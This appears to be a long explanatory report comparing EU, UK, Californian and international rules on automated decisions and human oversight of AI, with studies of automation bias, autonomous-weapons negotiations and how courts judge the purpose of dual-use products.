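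The ruling makes the scoring agency responsible for a decision it said it had not made. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. But the judges did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the prohibition to apply. The constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result depended on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. The ruling might not cover a bank that refused six in ten applicants with low scores. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff take part in decisions but follow the score nearly every time. That reading is plausible, though the Court never examined what any bank employee had done.

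The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered that question in April 2023, when it held that Uber had cut off several drivers by automated decision. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered the staff's role little more than symbolic. In 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedures and principles the company actually applied to their data. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed material to an authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

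EU law is stricter about decisions affecting people who work through online platforms. A 2024 directive requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law that accompanied the changes to the AI Act. The rewrite would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise among national governments that appeared to drop the rewrite. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October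 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The existing wording applies until the governments and Parliament reach a deal.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under these provisions, in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of, for example, a person's reliability or performance at work. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying kinds of involvement that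 do or do not qualify.

This wording deals with the empty signature more directly than the EU's does, but the same Act reduced what people gain by proving that no human was meaningfully involved. They are now usually entitled only to a set of procedures. An organisation in the UK may take most significant decisions by software alone, provided that it tells the people affected, lets them make representations, and gives them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion.

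### California's retreat from "facilitate"

California's privacy law directs a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, to give people rights over automated decision-making technology. The statute does not define the technology, so the agency had to, and it narrowed its definition with each major revision.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's first draft, from 27 November 2023, covered any system that processes personal information and uses computation to make or execute a decision or to "facilitate human decisionmaking", as quoted in Hunton Andrews Kurth's *California Privacy Protection Agency Publishes Draft Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Almost any office software facilitates decisions, but in March 2024 the agency changed the phrase to "substantially facilitate", meaning that a person uses the output as "a key factor". Its *Draft Risk Assessment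 and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024) gave the example of a score that a human reviewer treats as a primary factor. Spreadsheets were generally exempt, but a business that used spreadsheet formulas to decide whom to dismiss would have been covered.

Employers still objected. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency was exceeding its powers and intruding on work that belonged to the legislature and the governor. In May 2025 the agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace", and its board adopted the regulations on 24 July. A business now substantially replaces human decision-making only if it uses the output to decide "without human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must meet three conditions, which Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes from the final text:

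- They know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- They review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A reviewer who fails any of the three tests is effectively absent. "Substantially replace" therefore covers more than "replace" alone, because it includes decisions where a person was present but unable or unwilling to judge.

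The California Privacy Protection Agency explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it wanted to focus for now on the riskier uses, simplify compliance for businesses and move closer to other jurisdictions' privacy laws. It kept the option of widening the definition later. It also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list of significant decisions but kept lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027.

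The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises the heavy criticism of the change and the agency's replies. Some commenters warned that even "glancing" human involvement would now exempt a system, and that companies had already used this approach to avoid New York City's law on hiring algorithms. Others wanted the text to specify that reviewers need enough time and resources as well as authority. The agency refused to add those words, answering that the requirement was already there because a reviewer who analyses the output must devote the necessary time to it.

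Despite the refusal, that answer is useful to workers. If a court accepts it, a company cannot satisfy the second condition by giving a manager a few seconds to review each name. But the agency could have settled the matter by adding three or four words, and a court may wonder why it didn't.

### "Solely" and "primarily" in SB 947

California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) reports that Newsom shared the concern about AI at work but considered the restrictions too broad, and thought the privacy regulations already covered some of the uses. According to Fisher Phillips (2025), a firm that represents employers, Newsom's veto letter also criticised "unfocused notification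 requirements" that would apply even to "the most innocuous tools", such as scheduling software.

The point about notices was fair, because the version of SB 7 in LegiScan's *Bill Text* required written notice before an employer used a system for employment-related decisions, and it protected independent contractors as well as employees. The point about overlap was weaker. The privacy regulations stop applying once a competent reviewer has looked at the output and other relevant information, whereas SB 7 also imposed duties on employers who kept a human in the process.

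The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, came back in 2026 with SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines an automated decision system as one that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people, so it returns to something like the breadth of the privacy agency's first draft. What an employer must do then depends on how much it relies on the output:

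- **Solely.** An employer may not rely solely on a system when it disciplines or dismisses someone.
- **Primarily.** An employer that relies primarily on a system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

The employer must also tell the worker in writing, when it announces the decision, that it relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the output. The notice must name a human contact. The worker can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. Each breach carries a $500 penalty.

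SB 947 defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". Fisher Phillips complained that its predecessor, SB 7, gave no guidance on where one ended and the other began, and the same complaint applies to SB 947. That boundary matters less than the one between relying primarily on a system and merely consulting it. Relying on the output without corroboration is unlawful whether the reliance is sole or primary, but an employer who merely consults the system owes neither corroboration nor notice. Workers cannot see which of these happened, so the legislature shifted the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

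The provision that shifts the burden is carelessly drafted. It applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the rest of the law refers to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" is left over from earlier versions that covered contractors such as app-based drivers. A court would probably interpret the phrase to include dismissal, but an employer's lawyer could argue that it doesn't.

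Corroboration may also be a weaker check than it sounds. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill referred to "independent corroboration", but the enacted text accepts the data that produced the output, as well as personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews. Checking a score against its own inputs can reveal a miscalculation, but not an important omission from those inputs.

The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed contractors from the bill, along with workers' rights to sue for damages and to get a copy of the last twelve months of their data. An earlier draft described by Mondaq would have banned predictive analysis of workers' behaviour, whether or not a human was involved. The final law has a much narrower ban, which forbids employers to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

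### One dismissal under four tests

Suppose a warehouse company employs 300 packers. Its software ranks them every month by speed, errors and absences, and recommends dismissing the bottom three. A manager opens each file, looks at the score and a graph, and signs. She understands how the score works and has the authority to refuse. In two years she has signed 71 of 72 recommendations. This month, one of the three packers spent most of her shifts beside a conveyor belt that kept breaking down. The packer's supervisor knows about the belt, but the software has no data on it and the manager doesn't ask.

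| Rule | Test | Likely answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | Did software alone take the decision, or did the company draw strongly on its score? | Probably yes | The dismissal is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK rules of 2025 | Was there meaningful human involvement? | Probably not | The company may dismiss her, but must inform her, hear her and provide human intervention |
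| California privacy regulations | Did the reviewer meet all three conditions? | No, because she looked at nothing besides the output | Notice before use, access to information, and a right to opt out or appeal to a human |
| SB 947 | Did the employer rely solely or primarily on the output, and did a human corroborate it? | At least primarily, without corroboration | The dismissal breaks the law, with a $500 penalty |

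All four tests cover this manager, but the EU result is the least certain. The company could argue that the SCHUFA ruling was about scores that pass from one organisation to another. Here the employer produces both the ranking and the decision, so it can explain everything itself and there is no gap in legal protection. The packer would cite the Uber case, since the manager's involvement looks symbolic after agreeing 71 times out of 72 with only a glance at a graph. If Article 22 applies, the company needs an exception. Consent is doubtful because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. The contract exception is also doubtful because the manager could have decided without the ranking, though the Commission's proposal would remove that objection.

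In the UK, the answer could change if the absences in the formula include sick leave. The ranking would then probably use health data, and the company would need explicit consent or have to rely on one of the narrower exceptions for sensitive data.

The tests can give different results if the manager reads the packer's scan records, talks to the supervisor and hears about the conveyor belt, but signs anyway because head office expects three names. California's privacy regulations no longer apply, because she knew how to read the output, reviewed other relevant information and had the authority to refuse. The UK test probably gives the same result. Under SB 947, she can point to the scan records, which do show a slow month, unless she concluded that the score was misleading, and the packer's lawyer would certainly ask whether she had.

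In the EU, the packer could still point to the 71 signatures. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the pattern of outcomes matters, whereas the Californian regulator considers what the reviewer knew, did and could have done in the particular case. A careful manager with an excellent ranking might also agree 71 times out of 72, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that the reviewer wasn't thinking. But a company can satisfy a test of conduct on paper by training its managers, attaching the records to each file and telling everyone that they are free to disagree. Which approach protects workers better depends largely on whether reviewers correct errors in practice.

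The laws also differ on what is wrong with the dismissal. Under EU law, software should not make such a decision without a special reason. Under UK law, the dismissal is wrong only if the packer gets no chance to respond. In California, employers can dismiss most workers without giving a reason, so the manager could lawfully have chosen the same packer herself over something as trivial as a haircut. SB 947 protects workers from being dismissed on an unchecked score, but it does not ensure that the person who checks the score has a good reason for the dismissal.

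### Roles reserved for people

Some legislators have reserved a whole task or profession for humans instead of examining each decision. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a doctor or another qualified health professional make any decision to refuse, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may still use software to sort requests. Arizona and Texas passed similar laws in 2025.

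Therapy has stronger protection. An Illinois law of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide it. They can use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but AI may not make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada adopted similar restrictions the same year and barred public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of school counsellors, psychologists and social workers. California in 2024 and Illinois in 2025 required community colleges to put a qualified human instructor in charge of each course.

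Such rules are easier to enforce than a test of "meaningful" involvement, because an inspector can ask to see a licence. They also go further by overriding the client's own choice to delegate. A person can consent to an automated decision under Article 22, but a client in Illinois cannot make AI therapy lawful by agreeing to it. The best reason for this is that people in a mental-health crisis may struggle to judge what a chatbot offers. But banning AI therapy does not give a human therapist to someone on a six-month waiting list. They may get no help, or turn to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody markets as therapy and that the law may not cover.

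A rule that reserves a role for a person does not ensure that the person does the work. A college can appoint a qualified instructor who reads out lectures written by AI and confirms grades proposed by AI. The students then legally have a human teacher, but the rule leaves open how much that teacher must contribute.

### Relationships and occupations

No comparable rule reserves friendship for humans. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software and should take a break. New York requires similar reminders that the companion is not human. A teenager can dismiss such a reminder and keep chatting. A stricter law would have to define when a chatbot has displaced a friend, and officials would need to inquire into people's private lives to apply it.

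Occupations fall almost entirely outside the rules on decisions. If the warehouse company bought robots and dismissed all 300 packers, none of the four tests would stop it, as long as a human at head office had really made the decision. Other laws mostly give workers time or information. Since 2025, New York has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs to say whether automation is a cause. Fisher Phillips (2026) described a Californian proposal for 90 days' notice of layoffs due to AI.

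China offers a rare example of a stronger rule. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company had dismissed a worker after AI took over the job. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own business choice, and therefore not the kind of major change in circumstances that allows an employer to end a contract. This makes the employer bear part of the cost of replacing its current workers, but it does not preserve the occupation, since the company can still stop hiring.

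California's AB 2027, introduced in 2026, addresses a more specific grievance, that employers can use workers' own data to train the systems that replace them. If packers could withhold their scan records from training, they would have something to bargain with. This protection would be weak wherever the company could buy a system already trained on other people's work.

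## Human review: when a person in the process really decides

The warehouse manager who signed 71 of 72 dismissals knew how to read the score and had the authority to reject it. Most laws on automated decisions rely on someone like her to catch the software's mistakes. Whether her review is a real decision or a formality depends on how people behave after a machine has given them an answer.

### What Article 14 requires

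Article 14 of the AI Act governs human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the fourth paragraph, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much;
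- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene in the system's operation or bring it safely to a halt.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system builds human oversight measures into the product, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision.

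The wording on automation bias is weak because it requires only awareness that people may rely too heavily on the output. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning achieves that, even though people can be aware of a bias and still be swayed by it. A stricter reading would start from the word "effectively" in the first paragraph. A provider whose own tests showed that overseers missed most errors could hardly maintain that people can oversee the system effectively. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

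Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, having one person confirm and another countersign would not satisfy this. If each reviewer wrongly confirms half of all false matches and their mistakes are independent, a quarter of the false matches get through. If they make the same mistakes, for example because blurred photographs mislead them both, half still get through. National or EU law can also lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty, if legislators find it disproportionate.

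### Green's critique and the evidence since

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green (2022), is the best-known critique of such rules. Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. As a result, he argued, the policies give governments a false sense of security, lend legitimacy to flawed software, and let agencies and vendors blame front-line staff when the software fails. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit that justification to democratic review.

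Later experiments mostly support the claim about ability. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time.

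Expertise reduces the errors people make when an AI suggestion is wrong, but doesn't eliminate them. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from AI. The most experienced group gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

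Training does not solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half could consult sound advice from a chatbot. The others could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and their diagnostic accuracy was about 73%, compared with 85% in the first group. The doctors presumably knew about automation bias, and the relevant line of Article 14 requires only that awareness.

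Field data matter more than laboratory results because laboratory volunteers have little at stake. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, so this figure doesn't prove that the clerks were careless, but a tool this crude is unlikely to have been right 99.4% of the time.

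In experiments in the Netherlands published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people, including 1,345 civil servants, were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which replacing the software with a human adviser would not remove.

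Reviewers who do use their own judgement often make decisions worse. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two working alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either. So reviewers add accuracy mainly by using knowledge that the software lacks, and an oversight rule that gives them only the software's output wastes their time.

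### Two hundred files in a day

The housing clerk in DG Humana's example had twelve seconds for each of two hundred names. If her employer gave her an eight-hour day instead, she would have 2.4 minutes per file, which is twelve times as long. An hour for lunch would reduce that to 2.1 minutes.

| Condition | Can she meet it in 2.4 minutes? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits (Article 14) | Yes, if her training takes place on another day |
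| Remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Yes |
| Interpret the output (Article 14) | Usually, if it is a score with a short explanation |
| Disregard or reverse the output (Article 14) | Yes, but each reversal may take time from other files |
| Halt the system (Article 14) | Yes |
| Analyse the output and other relevant information (California's privacy regulations) | Only if the file is very short |
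| Meaningful involvement (UK) | Doubtful in any difficult case |

The clerk can have every ability on Article 14's list and still be unable to judge most of the files. The extra work of disagreeing makes this worse. She can agree with one click, but if her office requires a written justification that takes twelve minutes, each reversal uses up the time for five files. After ten reversals, she has 360 minutes left for the other 190 applicants, or 1.9 minutes each.

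She could divide her time unevenly, spending one minute on each of 190 files and 29 minutes on each of the other ten. This is probably the best use of her day, but she has to pick the ten at a glance, so she will miss any mistake that looks ordinary. If the software picks them by flagging cases where its confidence is low, she will never examine the errors it made with high confidence.

We could learn as little from her rate of agreement as from the warehouse manager's. Suppose the software is wrong about ten of the 200 applicants. A perfect reviewer would agree with it 190 times, or 95% of the time. A reviewer who caught only two errors would agree 99% of the time, and one who checked nothing would agree every time. To tell these reviewers apart, a manager could plant a few files with known errors and count how many the reviewer corrected.

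People come to trust accurate software and are then less likely to notice when it fails. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the accuracy-trust paradox and concludes that more capable systems will be harder to supervise. If the error rate fell to one file in a thousand, the clerk would receive one faulty file a week and would have to read the 999 correct ones just as carefully to find it.

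### Control without a finger on the button

Time per file cannot be the whole test, since a person can control something without watching it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an alternative in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, on which people control their actions if the mechanism that produces them responds to reasons and is their own. For machines this becomes two conditions:

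- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

On this account, meaningful control doesn't require a human to approve every output, and such approval isn't enough to establish it. A lift that stops when something blocks the door is under meaningful control although nobody supervises it. The warehouse ranking fails the tracking condition despite the manager's signature, because a broken conveyor belt is a reason not to dismiss the packer, yet the software would produce the same ranking with or without it. The ranking probably fails the tracing condition too, because the manager knows how the score works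 but not what it omits. The engineers may know about the omissions, but they have never thought of themselves as dismissing anyone.

The account explains why adding a reviewer so often achieves little, but it is harder to turn into a rule, because someone has to say which reasons are relevant. If the employer's reasons are the relevant ones, a system that ruthlessly cut costs could be under perfect control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require moral reasons, which may exclude that case, but then any disagreement about what is fair becomes a disagreement about whether the system is under control. Meaningful human control ensures that someone answers for the system, but even a system that meets both conditions may give the people subject to it, such as the housing applicant, no say in the decision.

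### Autonomous weapons

Diplomats have debated human control of weapons for longer than legislators have debated hiring software. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

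The group's central phrase, in the December 2025 draft, was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" secure it through measures such as these:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
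- a means of deactivating the weapon in time.

Most of these apply before the weapon selects a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair had asked delegations whether control could be exercised at that stage. Under the draft, in effect, it can. This is close to the tracking condition, under which a commander can control a weapon by choosing where and for how long it operates. But no commander can set limits for events nobody expects, such as a school bus breaking down inside the permitted area.

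The draft is weaker on traceability. An earlier version called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the deletion of those words and asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The draft also says that states cannot transfer responsibility to machines, but without traceable effects it may be hard to establish which human is responsible. It calls for automation bias to be mitigated "as much as possible".

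States read even this wording differently. Turkey's delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript of the group's September session, that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia wants each state to decide the forms and methods of control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute.

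The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, a decision the states put off until the drafting is finished, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate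 negotiation mandate" and still wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

The definition the experts adopted may matter more than the dispute over a treaty. It covers systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The chair recorded that a system's capability is decisive, not the purpose it was designed for. The definition therefore covers a drone that can attack alone, even if its operators normally approve each strike. But it probably excludes software that only recommends targets and needs a person to order the attack, however briefly that person reviews the recommendation. An agreement based on this definition would then not cover the kind of system that armies already use on the largest scale.

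### Maven and the Minab school strike

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The version built by the software company Palantir combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and prioritise targets. In 2024 the researcher Emelia Probasco reported that an American army corps using Maven had achieved targeting efficiency comparable to that of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If a hundredth of the staff handle the same number of targets, only about a hundredth as much human attention is available for each one.

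In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

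The average rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long anyone looked at the school, because many people may have worked in parallel and staff may have prepared some targets months earlier. For example, twenty people each working a twelve-hour shift would have had an average of 14.4 minutes of one person's time for each target.

The three reported causes would also call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer with a whole hour and the same records might still have approved the strike, because the records lacked a recent photograph. If commanders ignored warnings, the failure lay in the chain of command. Only over-reliance on AI would be the kind of review failure that the experiments studied. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, Minab is weak evidence about automation bias. It is better evidence against treating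 a human's final decision as a safeguard in itself, because a human made the final decision there, according to Amodei.

### What imperfect review can still do

Green's critics can accept most of this evidence and still defend human review. Their best example comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score and decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had information from the call that the software did not use. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied the same office and estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which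 the county investigated Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

Reviewers can therefore catch gross errors when they have their own source of information. A clerk who knows that an applicant died last year will correct the file in well under 2.4 minutes. She is much less likely to notice that the software slightly undervalues everyone from one district, because no single file looks wrong.

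Accountability is the second argument for keeping a reviewer. A named official can explain a decision, apologise for it and lose her job over it. In the weapons talks, one delegation argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime, according to a United Nations transcript. But the person nearest to the decision does not always deserve the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people who are blamed for a system they barely controlled "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The AI Act could encourage this kind of blame, because IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that how closely an overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter once harm occurs. If an employer allows a clerk 2.4 minutes per file, the employer should be responsible for what the clerk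 misses.

The strongest argument for human review is a route of appeal, because an appeal gives the reviewer new information. The packer can tell an appeal officer about the conveyor belt, which her score does not show. Appeals also make better use of scarce time. The 480 minutes that the clerk spends on 200 files would be enough for sixteen half-hour appeals. But many people with a good case never appeal, because they do not know that software was involved, cannot wait or assume they will lose. An office that relied on appeals alone would therefore miss errors affecting the people least able to complain. Appeals also work only where someone can undo the harm. A housing office can put an applicant back on the list, but a military reviewer has to find the mistake before the strike, which requires enough time and information from outside the system under review.

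## How established law judges the purpose of dual-use things

Human reviewers can only correct a system already in use. A legislator who wants to keep a harmful product off the market has to classify it earlier, often by its purpose. But makers seldom admit to a forbidden purpose, and the same product may also have good uses. Courts faced this problem long before AI, in cases about video recorders, glass pipes, hidden microphones and poisonous chemicals. They have inferred a product's purpose from its design, how a shop sells it, what customers do with it, what its maker claims about it and why its owner keeps it, and the outcome often depends on which of these a court considers.

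### Design

US copyright law bans tools for breaking digital locks, such as the encryption on a film disc. Under section 1201, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, a copyright owner can show in any of three ways that a tool is illegal:

- **Design.** Someone designed or produced it primarily to get round the lock.
- **Other uses.** Apart from getting round the lock, it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use.
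- **Marketing.** The seller, or someone working with the seller, markets it for getting round the lock, and the seller knows this.

Because meeting any one of these tests is enough, a seller whose advertisements never mention breaking locks can still be liable because of how the product is designed. Adding a trivial second function doesn't help if hardly anyone would pay for it. The ban also covers any "component, or part thereof", so a company cannot avoid it by putting a lock-breaking module inside a larger, lawful program.

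Makers have mostly defended their products by pointing to how customers use them. In 2004 a company called 321 Studios argued that people used its DVD-copying software to back up films they owned. A federal court in California ruled against it, holding that customers' later uses, legal or illegal, were irrelevant to whether the software broke the law.

Taken literally, the design test can cover products that don't threaten anyone's copyright. Chamberlain, which made garage-door openers, sued a rival under section 1201 for selling a universal remote control that worked with its openers. The openers contained copyrighted software, and the remote bypassed the code protecting it. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2004. It held that homeowners were entitled to open their own garages, and that Chamberlain had to prove the access was both unauthorised and connected to copyright infringement.

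Congress also exempted some reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. A security tester may make and distribute a lock-breaking tool solely for testing that the computer's owner or operator has authorised. Sharing the results directly with the system's developer is evidence of good faith. The copyright owner has to prove what the tool is for. A defendant who claims an honest reason for having it normally has to prove that an exemption applies.

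Congress chose a simpler design test for hidden microphones in 1968. It is a crime under section 2512 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title to make, possess or sell a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications, if the device crosses state lines. The prosecution must prove that the defendant knew or had reason to know this about the design, but not that anyone was overheard. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

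The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* lists devices that legislators meant to prohibit, including a transmitter in a martini olive and microphones disguised as wristwatches and staplers. Legislators expressly excluded the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events. Such a microphone could also pick up a private conversation, but broadcasters have an ordinary use for it, whereas they have no use for a disguised one. Telephone companies and government agencies may possess even the prohibited devices in the normal course of their work.

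A separate clause makes it an offence to advertise an ordinary tape recorder for secret interception, although the recorder itself is legal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, this applies even if the advertised recordings would be lawful because one party to the conversation consents.

Software can fall under section 2512 too. In 2014 Hammad Akbar pleaded guilty to selling and advertising StealthGenie, an app for secretly monitoring other people's phones, and paid a $500,000 fine. Companies often market similar apps for supervising children or employees. A prosecutor can reply that an employer who supervises staff openly doesn't need an app that hides its icon.

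The 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), adds intent to the design test. Article 6 requires states to criminalise making or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers, if the person intends someone to use it for such an offence.

According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters considered limiting this wording to devices designed exclusively for crime, but expected prosecutors to find that almost impossible to prove. They also rejected covering every device and letting intent alone decide. The compromise requires that the device be designed primarily for crime and that the person directly intend it to be used for crime. The drafters expected the design requirement alone to exclude most dual-use devices.

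Prosecutors therefore have to prove more than copyright owners do under section 1201, where any one of three alternatives is enough. The extra requirement protects security companies, which write much the same password-cracking programs as criminals do. Article 6 also expressly excludes tools for authorised testing. The convention drops the design requirement for stolen passwords. Nobody designs a password primarily to commit a crime, so the case depends on what the accused meant to do with it.

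### Objective features and the way a shop sells

A pipe for cannabis may look much like a pipe for tobacco, so American drug laws also consider how the shop markets it. The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Flipside, a shop that sold records, pipes and roach clips (which hold the end of a cannabis cigarette), complained that it could not tell which goods the village meant.

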